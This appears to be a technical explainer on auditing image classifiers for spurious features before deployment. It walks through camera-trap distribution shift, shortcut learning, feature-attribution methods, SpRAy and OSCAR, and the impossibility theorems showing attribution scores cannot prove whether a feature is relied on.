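# Auditing a model for spurious features before deployment with feature attribution, individual conditional expectation curves and counterfactual explanations

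## What is a spurious feature, and why can a model that relies on one pass its tests?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or a diagnosis to a scan. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Features are the properties of the input that the model can use, and training doesn't specify which ones it should use. Any feature that correlates with the label in the training data helps reduce the error, including features that correlate with it only because of where or how somebody collected the examples.

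A spurious feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data through an association that may not hold elsewhere. In the standard example, most photographs of cows include grass, so a model can do well at identifying cows by detecting grass, but it can fail when a cow is on a beach. Auditing a model for spurious features means trying to find out, before deployment, how much its predictions depend on them.

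Developers usually check a model by keeping some labelled examples out of training and measuring its accuracy on them. The examples in this held-out test come from the same sources as the training data, such as the same cameras or clinics. An external test uses data from a site or source that supplied no training data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. A model that relies on a spurious feature can do well on the held-out test and then fail when a shift breaks the association between that feature and the label.

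### Known cameras and new cameras

Wildlife cameras show the problem unusually clearly. Ecologists fix a camera trap in one spot, and it takes a picture when it senses heat or motion. Since it never moves, it photographs the same background thousands of times, with different animals passing through. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest to train and test a classifier that names 15 kinds of animal. Ten cameras supplied the training images. The researchers tested the classifier on pictures the same ten cameras had taken on other days (a held-out test) and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training (an external test).

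On whole images, the classifier was wrong 19.06% of the time at the known sites and 41.04% of the time at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each image to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at known sites. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so a difference in species probably does not explain the gap. Adding more training images from the same sites did not close the gap either. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images per site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

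This suggests that the background is the cause but does not prove it, because a new site also brings different lighting, cameras and viewing angles. Removing the background is a more direct check. Vyskočil and Picek (2024) did this with the same images, known as the CCT20 dataset, in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*. They trained each of three newer classifiers in three ways: on whole images, on crops from an animal detector called MegaDetector, and on crops from which Segment Anything had deleted the background pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent at known sites, then at a new site, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

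| Classifier | Whole image | Cropped animal | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 84.4 → 54.4 (30.0) | 89.6 → 75.2 (14.4) | 87.3 → 70.8 (16.5) |
| BEiTV2 | 85.9 → 53.0 (32.9) | 90.1 → 75.0 (15.1) | 89.2 → 75.5 (13.7) |
| EfficientViT-L3 | 83.5 → 60.4 (23.1) | 87.2 → 76.9 (10.3) | 85.5 → 74.2 (11.3) |

Cropping cuts the loss by about half. Deleting the remaining background makes little further difference, shrinking the loss slightly for one classifier and increasing it slightly for the other two. A crop also shows the animal at higher resolution, so not all of the gain comes from hiding the scenery. The background removal is imperfect too, because Segment Anything starts to fail on infrared pictures and small animals. The comparison uses the dataset's validation images, in which "new" means a single camera with its own peculiar mix of species, so the table is better evidence for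 how the three treatments rank than for how large the loss is at new sites in general. The loss is still 11 points or more with the background gone, which suggests that the background was a large part of the problem but not all of it.

The 2018 error rates are out of date because they come from an older network, and classifying whole images is no longer the usual practice. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) reports wide use of pipelines that detect the animal first and then classify the cropped image. It also reports about 90% accuracy for three related models on 1,850 British images from contributors who had no images in the training archive. The 2024 comparison is closer to current methods, but it also predates the newest models.

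Recognising species at new camera-trap sites is still difficult. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images, at 546 camera traps without adapting it to any of them. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was only 50–80% at another 162. These figures do not separate the effect of background from other causes. The study also found that backgrounds and animal populations change over time at a fixed camera, so a site can become "new" to a model even if nobody moves the camera. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports a false-negative rate of 0.17% for a detector of British wildlife, but warns that this is not evidence that the detector will work as well with a new site, camera model or season, because such models "tend to learn the cameras as much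 as the animals".

### Shortcut learning and Clever Hans

Researchers call this pattern shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. They demonstrate this with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training image, the star is at the top right or bottom left, and the moon is at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would classify these images correctly. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

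No held-out test could have given the warning, because all three rules give the right answers on images with the old layout. A high score on those images is equally good evidence for each rule. Distinguishing the rules requires images on which they give different answers, and a random split of one dataset contains such images only by luck.

An older name for reliance on a spurious feature is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin who appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, tapping out answers with a hoof for his owner, Wilhelm von Osten. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested Hans with large blinders on. In *Clever Hans* (1911), Pfungst reported that the horse answered 89% of questions correctly in the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, and 6% (two answers) in the 35 trials where he could not. Hans also failed when the questioner did not know the answer. His cue was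 a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without noticing when the count reached the right number. His public performances resembled held-out tests in which the questions were new but the cue was still present. Pfungst revealed the horse's reliance on the cue by removing it and leaving the rest of the situation unchanged.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that an image classifier with excellent test accuracy on horses relied on a source tag in the corner of some pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried the tag, which nobody had noticed. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the predictions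 of a second model trained on the same pictures.

Training readily produces models that rely on spurious features, partly because of its objective. Standard training minimises the average error over the examples without accounting for which attributes are spurious, so it tends to favour a spurious attribute that is strongly tied to the label and easier to learn than the real one (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). The spurious feature may also be less noisy than the relevant one, which makes it the better predictor on the data at hand (Steinmann and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*). Validation and test splits often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so scores stay high through model selection (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,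 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

### Spurious in the data, relied on by the model

"Spurious" has a stricter meaning in statistics, where it describes any correlation that is not causal. A correlation can be spurious in this sense and still be useful for prediction. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, since both follow the phase of the moon, but the link is stable, so a model could predict one from the other quite well. Their review of the literature found that machine-learning researchers seldom apply the causal test. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it will not generalise, a human would not use it, or using it does harm. For an audit before deployment, the relevant objection is failure to generalise, because a non-causal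 feature does not harm accuracy if its correlation holds everywhere.

Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues note that a picture's background is irrelevant to classifying a bird by its anatomy but essential to classifying its habitat. They also distinguish associations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time on water, from those that arise in sampling, as when only the waterbird photographs happen to carry a photographer's signature. Better sampling can remove the second kind but not the first, which is one reason a larger dataset doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid spurious features.

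For auditing, it matters more to distinguish a spurious association in the data from a model's reliance on it. A model relies on a feature to the degree that its output changes when that feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, builds its method on this distinction, treating the attributes that a model exploits as a possibly small subset of those that correlate with the label. The two horse classifiers had the same pictures and the same tag available, but only one relied on the tag. Searching the dataset for suspicious correlations will therefore find candidates, but an auditor still has to test whether the model relies on them.

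### A model small enough to check by hand

The whole problem fits into a model with two features. Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, equally often; say, bobcat or coyote. The evidence from the animal itself, *a*, is also +1 or −1 and equals *y* in 90% of cases, since some animals are blurred or half hidden. The background, *b*, equals *y* in 95% of cases, because in the training data one species mostly turned up at cameras with one kind of scenery. Given *y*, the two are independent. The model computes the score

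*s* = *a* + 3*b*

and predicts the sign of *s*. As 3*b* is always larger in size than *a*, the sign of the score is always the sign of *b*. The animal can raise or lower the score but can never change the prediction.

There are four kinds of image. The last two columns show how common each is in a held-out test and at a new site where the background is uninformative, meaning that *b* equals *y* only half the time.

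| Animal evidence | Background | Prediction | Held-out test | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | right | 85.5% | 45% |
| misleading | correct | right | 9.5% | 5% |
| correct | misleading | wrong | 4.5% | 45% |
| misleading | misleading | wrong | 0.5% | 5% |

Adding the two "right" rows gives an accuracy of 95% on the held-out test and 50% at the new site, the same as random guessing. A model that uses only *a* is right whenever the animal evidence is correct, which is 90% of the time in both settings. A developer who picks the model with the better held-out score will therefore pick the one whose accuracy falls to 50% at the new site.

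Better training on this data could not have helped either. The two features disagree in 14% of held-out images (9.5% plus 4.5%), and the background indicates the correct label in about two-thirds of those. Any rule that follows the animal when they disagree therefore loses accuracy on the held-out test. The shortcut already reaches 95% there, the highest accuracy possible for a rule that uses only *a* and *b*. That figure is accurate for sites that resemble the training sites.

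The background is misleading in 5% of the held-out test images, and the model gets all of those wrong. Anyone who had labelled the backgrounds could see this by sorting the test images by background. But few people have such labels, and Delzer and Bender found that images that go against the correlation were so scarce in realistic validation sets that using them to choose between models became unreliable.

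### Measuring reliance instead of guessing the site

An external test is much better than none. A common benchmark for tumour detection, which *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) uses among others, takes training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. The result applies only to the fourth hospital. In the small model, accuracy would be 95% at an external site where *b* still equals *y* in 95% of cases, but it might be 50% at the next site, or 5% if the association were reversed. To choose an external test that reveals the problem, the developer has to guess in advance which association will break.

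An audit of reliance starts from the model instead. In any image, switching *b* alone moves the score by 6 and always changes the prediction, while switching *a* alone moves the score by 2 and never changes the prediction. A developer can measure these effects without data from any future site. The effects alone do not predict how much accuracy the model will lose at a given site, because that also depends on how much the link between *b* and *y* has changed there. But they show that the model's accuracy depends on this link, and a developer can act on that without knowing where the model will fail.

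This is easy with two labelled switches, but in a photograph nobody has marked which pixels are *b*, and the auditor may not suspect the background at all. Three families of explanation method can help. Feature attribution scores each input feature for its part in one prediction; for images, the scores form a saliency map, which shows the regions that contributed to the prediction. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's prediction for one example as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input, found by a search procedure, that changes the model's prediction.

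## What does feature attribution tell an auditor?

Feature attribution usually explains the score a model gives to one class, before the model turns its scores into probabilities. It assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to that score. For a photograph, these numbers form a saliency map, which developers usually display as a heatmap over the picture.

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute these numbers, and the results often differ for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from choices that users rarely see, including what to compare the prediction with. Most methods compare the model's score *f*(*x*) for the input with its score *f*(*x′*) for a baseline, a reference input in which the features count as absent. Many of them divide the difference among the *n* features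 so that the attributions φ add up to it exactly:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)

Researchers call this property completeness.

### How the main methods compute a score

The input gradient, ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, is the simplest attribution. It measures how fast the score would change if feature *i* changed by a tiny amount. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network and no baseline. But the gradient can be close to zero for a feature that matters a lot. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with a single feature, *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*⁻⁵ˣ. The score rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 0.993 at *x* = 1, and the feature accounts for the whole increase. Yet the curve is almost flat at *x* = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. A strong spurious cue can push a real model's score into a similarly flat region, where a gradient map would barely show the cue.

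Integrated gradients fix this by adding up gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. The auditor picks a baseline and generates a series of inputs, typically 20 to 300, that blend the baseline into the real input in small steps. The method averages the gradients over these steps and multiplies each feature's average by the amount the feature has changed:

φᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

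In the single-feature example this gives 0.993, the full difference. The attribution measures how much of the change in score accumulates through feature *i* while all the features move together from baseline to input.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it jointly. SHAP is the family of methods that applies them to models. Start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and record how much the score changes when feature *i* arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in the set *S* are present, then

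φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. There are 2ⁿ sets of features to evaluate, so an exact calculation is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features, and in practice most SHAP software works from a sample. Decision trees are an exception, because an algorithm called TreeSHAP can use their structure to compute exact values quickly.

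LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) builds a simple stand-in for the model that is accurate only near one input. For an image, it groups the pixels into patches, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the model's score from which patches are visible. Let *z* record the visible patches in a copy (1 for visible, 0 for hidden), let *h*(*z*) be the model's score on that copy, and let *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *wₙzₙ* be the linear formula. LIME chooses the coefficients *w* that minimise

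Σ π(*z*) [*h*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

Here π(*z*) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω(*g*) penalizes complicated formulas. The attributions are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the model around this input, so they depend on how LIME hides a patch and how quickly π falls off. The widely used KernelSHAP runs the same regression with no penalty and one particular choice of π, which produces Shapley values.

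Occlusion is the most direct method. It covers one patch with a reference value, such as grey, and records how far the score falls:

φ(patch) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the patch covered)

Occlusion measures the effect of removing one feature and leaving everything else in place, which is close to the definition of reliance. It misses reliance on features that duplicate each other. Suppose a watermark in either of two corners is enough to raise the score from 0 to 1, and a picture has both. Covering one corner doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives each watermark 0. The Shapley value averages each watermark's effect over the orders in which the two can be added. Only the first one added raises the score, and each is first in half the orders, so each gets ½.

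Two more methods appear often in audits of image models. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer, weights each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, and adds them up to give a coarse map of the regions that favour the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, so the shares in every layer, down to the pixels, add up to the output score.

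LIME, occlusion and KernelSHAP only require running the model, so an outside auditor can use them without seeing its internals. The other methods for neural networks require access to gradients or activations.

### The small model and the choice of baseline

The small model of bobcats and coyotes computes *s* = *a* + 3*b*, where *a* is the evidence from the animal and *b* is the background. An image with *a* = *b* = +1 scores 4, and the baseline is zero for both features. The gradient is 1 for the animal and 3 for the background everywhere, because the model is linear. Both features move from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients also give 1 and 3. For the Shapley values, adding the animal raises the score from 0 to 1 if it comes first and from 3 to 4 if it comes after the background. The average is 1, and the same steps give 3 for the background. Covering the animal lowers the score by 1, and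 covering the background lowers it by 3. LIME's linear formula can match this model perfectly, so without a penalty it also returns 1 and 3.

Every method therefore gives 1 to the animal and 3 to the background, which add up to the score of 4. This correctly ranks the background above the animal, but an auditor could still wrongly conclude that the animal determines a quarter of the decision. The animal supplies a quarter of the score here, but it can never change the prediction.

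The methods agree here because the model is linear and the baseline is the same. Zero is a reasonable choice, since it is the average value of both features in the training data, but no actual image has *a* = 0 or *b* = 0. Other baselines give other attributions for the same image and the same model:

| Baseline | Animal | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the training data (*a* = 0, *b* = 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
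| Other species, other scenery (*a* = −1, *b* = −1) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Other species, same scenery (*a* = −1, *b* = +1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Same species, other scenery (*a* = +1, *b* = −1) | 0 | 6 | 6 |

When the baseline is an image of another species in the same scenery, the background gets an attribution of 0, although it decides every prediction this model makes. The zero is correct because the two images have the same background, so the background cannot explain any difference between their scores. A zero attribution only means that the feature contributed nothing to the difference from this baseline.

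The same thing happens with real images. Many implementations use a black image as the baseline. Integrated gradients then gives every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero, because *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* is zero, so a model could rely on a black border that doesn't appear in the map. Alternatives include the average training image (a uniform grey for ImageNet, a large photograph collection), a blurred copy of the input, or many training images used as baselines in turn, with the resulting attributions averaged. Sarpong and Commey report that switching from a zero baseline to the average can reverse the sign of the attribution for most features. An auditor should therefore state the baseline and try more than one.

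Shapley methods also require choosing how to fill in the absent features. The interventional version draws them from the baseline data, whatever the values of the present features. The conditional version fills in what usually accompanies the present features, which changes the attributions whenever features are correlated. In the small model, *a* and *b* both tend to match the label, so knowing that *a* = +1 raises the expected value of *b* from 0 to 0.72, and vice versa. The expected score is then 1 + 3 × 0.72 = 3.16 with only the animal known, and 3 + 0.72 = 3.72 with only the background known. The animal adds 3.16 if it comes first and 4 − 3.72 = 0.28 if it comes second, for an average of 1.72. That leaves 2.28 for the background, so the two now look almost equally important.

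The problem is plainer with a model that ignores the animal completely and computes 3*b*. The conditional version would still attribute 1.08 of the model's score of 3 to the animal, while the interventional version would attribute 0. Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, where its output may be meaningless. The main objection to the conditional version is that it mixes correlations in the data with what the model does. The second problem is worse for an audit of what the model relies on, because the audit has to distinguish the model's behavior from correlations in the data.

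### From single maps to a whole dataset

A heatmap describes one prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that having experts study heatmaps one at a time was laborious, costly and hard to scale. A small sample of heatmaps can also be falsely reassuring. Delzer and Bender point out that many images don't contain the spurious feature, so their heatmaps can look sensible even if the model relies on the feature whenever it is present.

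If somebody has outlined the object in each image, the simplest summary is the share of attribution that falls outside the outline:

outside share = Σ |φᵢ| over pixels outside the object ÷ Σ |φᵢ| over all pixels

In the small model with a zero baseline, the outside share is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%, for every image. If the background fills 90% of a typical picture, a map of random noise would have an outside share of about 90%. Comparing the share with the background's area, or comparing two models on the same pictures, is therefore more informative than using any fixed threshold.

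A low share of attribution outside the object is weak evidence that a model is sound. Sarpong and Commey discuss two related measures: whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object's box, and how far the highest-scoring region overlaps the object. They warn that such measures don't distinguish an attribution that matches a human annotator's judgment from one that matches what the model uses. If a model relies on the background but the attribution method wrongly highlights the animal, the method still gets an excellent overlap score. Measures of this kind also miss any spurious feature inside the object's outline, such as a collar on a dog.

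SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced, requires no outlines. It sorts a large number of heatmaps into groups, on the assumption that similar heatmaps come from similar decision strategies. Delzer and Bender describe the steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image with LRP or a related method, and optionally shrink the heatmaps to reduce noise.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of heatmaps *hᵢ* and *hⱼ*, for instance as exp(−‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for very different ones. Keep only the links between near neighbours.
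3. Turn the resulting network of links into a matrix, and use its leading eigenvectors to give each heatmap a short list of coordinates.
4. Group the coordinates with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and have a person inspect a few images from each group.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a standard photograph collection, using the classifier that relied on a source tag. SpRAy separated four strategies for recognising a horse, including using a horse with its rider, using wooden hurdles and similar surroundings, and using the source tag in portrait-format pictures. An analyst could discover the tag without suspecting it beforehand, by looking at a group of pictures whose heatmaps all highlighted the same place.

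SpRAy's results are less impressive under harder conditions. Delzer and Bender tested it on nine versions of five datasets, mostly with only eight training images in each group that went against the spurious correlation. It worked well enough to label the images by spurious feature in five versions and failed in the other four, including both in which the spurious feature was a person's gender. Some of the successes required extensive tuning, and the researchers question whether anyone who didn't already know the spurious feature could have reproduced them. This doubt is serious because SpRAy's main attraction is finding features that nobody suspects.

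### Testing a suspected attribute with OSCAR

With SpRAy, a person must judge which groups of heatmaps are a problem. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces that judgement with a statistical test called OSCAR. The auditor names a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and supplies labels for it. OSCAR compares the audited model's heatmaps with those of two other models. The reference model is trained on the same task, using data in which the attribute is balanced across the task labels. The attribute model is trained to predict the attribute. If the audited model uses the attribute as a shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble the attribute model's in ways that the reference model's do not explain.

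The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute a map for every test image with each of the three models, using Grad-CAM or another attribution method.
2. Divide the images into regions, average the attribution within each region, and rank the regions in each image from most to least important.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images, which leaves one ranking per model.
4. Use linear regression to subtract from the audited model's ranking, and from the attribute model's ranking, everything that the reference model's ranking predicts.
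5. Correlate the two remainders. The result is a partial correlation, and shuffling the regions 10,000 times shows how often chance alone would produce one as large.

This was tested on deliberately biased models. For celebrity faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the 10,000 training pictures included only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The partial correlation was 0.85–0.97 for faces, 0.76–0.92 for a model that detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and 0.89 for a model that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sex was the suspected attribute for both medical models.

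A high partial correlation for a biased model means little unless it falls when the bias is reduced. Achara and colleagues therefore retrained the models with increasing shares of examples that contradicted the spurious correlation, up to 40% of the training set. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose, and the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. A simple correlation between the audited model and the attribute model, which doesn't control for the reference model, changed much less.

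They also tried a common alternative, checking whether a simple classifier can read the attribute from the audited model's internal features. For faces and a ResNet-50 network, the classifier could read gender almost perfectly from both the biased and the balanced model, with AUCs of 0.982 and 0.972 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the two models had very different accuracy for the worst-served group, so finding gender information in a model's features was a poor guide to whether the model relied on it.

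OSCAR also produces a map of the regions that contribute most to the partial correlation. The map highlighted the lower part of the face for the biased face models and was spread out for X-rays. To test the maps, the researchers turned down the model's internal features in the highlighted regions and turned up those in regions linked to the task. In the biased ResNet-50 face model, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 20.8% to 74.8%. Moving the map values to the wrong places left accuracy at 21.1% on average, which is good evidence that the location mattered. For X-rays, using the unaltered maps raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in another.

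OSCAR requires images that line up with each other, so that a region means the same thing in each one, and enough labelled data to train a balanced reference model. Anyone with a labelled, balanced test set can also compare accuracy between groups directly, and in these experiments that comparison had already exposed the problem. OSCAR adds evidence about where in the image the problem lies, but only for an attribute that someone has thought to name.

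### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR reduces each model to one ranking for the whole dataset, so it can hide a shortcut that appears in only some of the images, or in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026), by much of the same team, addresses this by comparing the same three models' rankings within each image, which produces two maps per image. The shortcut map marks regions that support the agreement between the audited model and the attribute model after removing what the reference model explains. The task map is made the same way, with the reference and attribute models swapped. An algorithm then describes each pair of maps as a mixture of a few recurring patterns, called shortcut groups, of which there are eight in the main experiments.

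To test whether the groups help an auditor decide which pictures to inspect, the researchers measured each group's error rate on half of a balanced test set. They used those rates to rank the images in the other half by risk, then counted how many of the model's errors fell in the riskiest 20%. Picking images at random would find 20% of the errors. The table gives the percentage found for models of two types, vision transformer (ViT) and ResNet-50, all trained on deliberately skewed data.

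| Images and task | Spurious attribute | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: blond hair | Gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Birds: waterbird or landbird | Land or water background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Chest X-rays: fluid around the lungs | Sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Lymph-node tissue: tumour | Medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Skin lesions: melanoma | Source collection | 40.2% | 31.5% |

This usefully reduces the work for a team that has to review images by hand, although the ranking relies on errors already measured on labelled data. The selection of individual images is also not very stable, since only about 26–53% of the selected images were the same when the researchers retrained the models from scratch.

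The groups are weaker evidence about which pixels the model uses. The researchers tested this by covering an eighth of each image. For ResNet-50 on birds, covering the regions with the highest task scores cut accuracy by 26.5 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for random regions, so the task maps had marked regions that the model relied on. Covering the regions with the highest shortcut scores should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served groups. With the group-level maps and ResNet-50, it narrowed the gap by 5.9 points for X-rays but widened it by 1.7 points for birds and 9.7 points for lymph-node tissue. The model may still have detected the shortcut from the rest of the image, or covering part of the image may have caused errors by making it look unnatural.

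The maps are also harder to interpret because of how the method scores a region. It multiplies two remainders, one from each model's ranking. The product is positive when both remainders are positive or both are negative, so a region can stand out because both models ranked it *lower* than expected. Achara and colleagues therefore warn against treating the maps as a measure of absolute importance or as causal evidence.

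### Where the cue is, and what it is

No saliency map can single out a spurious feature that is a property of the whole image, as the lymph-node images illustrate. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so one hospital's slides can be pinker or more purple than another's. If a model uses this tint to guess the diagnosis, there is no particular region for the map to highlight. The same applies to blur, contrast, resolution and brightness.

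Some spurious cues are in the same part of the image as the real evidence. Delzer and Bender used a set of microscope images in which the task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow. The correct sign is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Both properties belong to the follicle, so a heatmap centred on it can't show which one the model uses.

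In the small model, this can badly mislead an audit. Suppose that *b* is the overall brightness of the picture instead of its background, and that the animal fills 40% of the frame. The 3 units of attribution for brightness then spread evenly over all the pixels, so 1.2 of them land on the animal. With the 1 unit for the animal evidence itself, the animal's pixels hold 2.2 of the 4 units, or 55% of the attribution in 40% of the area. An auditor who saw the attribution concentrated on the animal might well approve the model, even though brightness would still decide every prediction.

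SpRAy can partly solve this problem by clustering attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where different properties are more likely to activate different channels. This can separate images by tint or texture even when their pixel maps look alike. But an auditor can't view those attributions as a picture, and has to compare the images in each cluster to work out what they have in common.

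Even when a heatmap clearly locates a cue, an auditor still has to guess which property of the cue matters. Delzer and Bender added a watermark to the corner of every face in one dataset and usually made it bolder when the person was smiling. The heatmaps clearly highlighted the watermark, but they could not show that its boldness mattered rather than its presence, shape or wording. To find that out, an auditor has to fade the watermark in a few pictures and see how the score changes.

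## Can an attribution score prove that a feature is used or ignored?

An attribution score may not show whether a model relies on a suspected feature, such as the boldness of a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, it is not safe to conclude that a model relies on a feature because its score is large, or that the model ignores it because its score is near zero.

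### Misleading scores in very small models

The problem arises even when a model *f* has a single feature *t*. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, every complete attribution method gives *t* a score of *f*(1) − *f*(0).

| Model | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: *t* | 1 | 1 |
| Capped ramp: min(1, *t*/0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| Hump: 4*t*(1 − *t*) | 0 | −4 |

The capped ramp reaches 1 at *t* = 0.8 and stays there, so lowering *t* from 1 to 0.9 has no effect. The same change lowers the straight line's output by 0.1, yet both models have an attribution of 1. The hump rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its attribution is 0, as if the model ignored the feature. But lowering *t* from 1 to 0.9 raises its output from 0 to 0.36.

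The same problem can arise with the bobcat and coyote model. The shortcut model's score is *s* = *a* + 3*b*, and a new model's is *s* = *a* + 3*b*² − 3. The background *b* is +1 or −1 in every real image, so *b*² is always 1 and the new model's score is *a*. It ignores the background, so it stays accurate at new sites, where the shortcut model fails. But for an image with *a* = *b* = +1 and a baseline of zero, the attributions are the same for both models, 1 for the animal and 3 for the background. The new model's 3 comes from the rise in its score between *b* = 0 and *b* = 1, where there are no real images.

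In this case an auditor can tell the two models apart in two ways. One is to look at an image with *b* = −1, where the background's attribution is −3 for the shortcut model and +3 for the new one. The other is to use the same animal in the other scenery as the baseline, which gives the background an attribution of 6 in the shortcut model and 0 in the new one. This second approach works because the baseline and input differ only in the feature the auditor wants to test. It turns the attribution into an intervention test, in which the auditor changes one suspected feature and measures the response.

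### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for the separate models. For a model that adds up separate functions of its features, *g*₁(*x*₁) + … + *gₙ*(*xₙ*), integrated gradients and interventional SHAP both give feature *i* the score *gᵢ*(*xᵢ*) − *gᵢ*(*x′ᵢ*), the same score it would get if *gᵢ* were the whole model. The two methods always agree on models of this kind, so an auditor who gets the same answer from both has no independent confirmation.

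Bilodeau and colleagues treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the model ignores a feature near the input, and the alternative that it relies on the feature there. The auditor sees only the attributions and applies some rule to them, such as "report reliance if the score exceeds 0.5". The rule's quality has two parts:

sensitivity = the lowest probability of reporting reliance, over all models that rely on the feature

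specificity = the lowest probability of clearing the feature, over all models that ignore it

For any rule at all, the theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Someone who ignored the model and reported reliance with probability *p* would have a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which also add up to 1. In this sense, the attributions are "no better than random guessing". This result concerns the worst case over models, so a rule could still be right about most of the models that developers train.

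The proof needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does little to restrict its behaviour farther away. Piecewise linear functions with a moderate number of pieces are rich enough, and neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. If it lay wholly inside, completeness would tie the scores directly to the model's behaviour there.

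Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input. For any target score *c*, one function can be flat at 1 between *t* = 0.8 and *t* = 1 and run in a straight line from 1 at *t* = 0.8 to 1 − *c* at *t* = 0. Another can slope steeply between 0.8 and 1 but have the same values as the first at *t* = 0 and *t* = 1. Both have an attribution of *c*. In a model that adds up one-feature functions, the same adjustment works for each feature separately, so two models can have identical lists of attributions although one relies on the suspected feature near the input and the other ignores it there. A rule that uses only the attributions must report reliance with the same probability *p* for both models, so its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*. Requiring a higher score doesn't help, because a function that is flat near the input can have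 an attribution of 50 as easily as 1.

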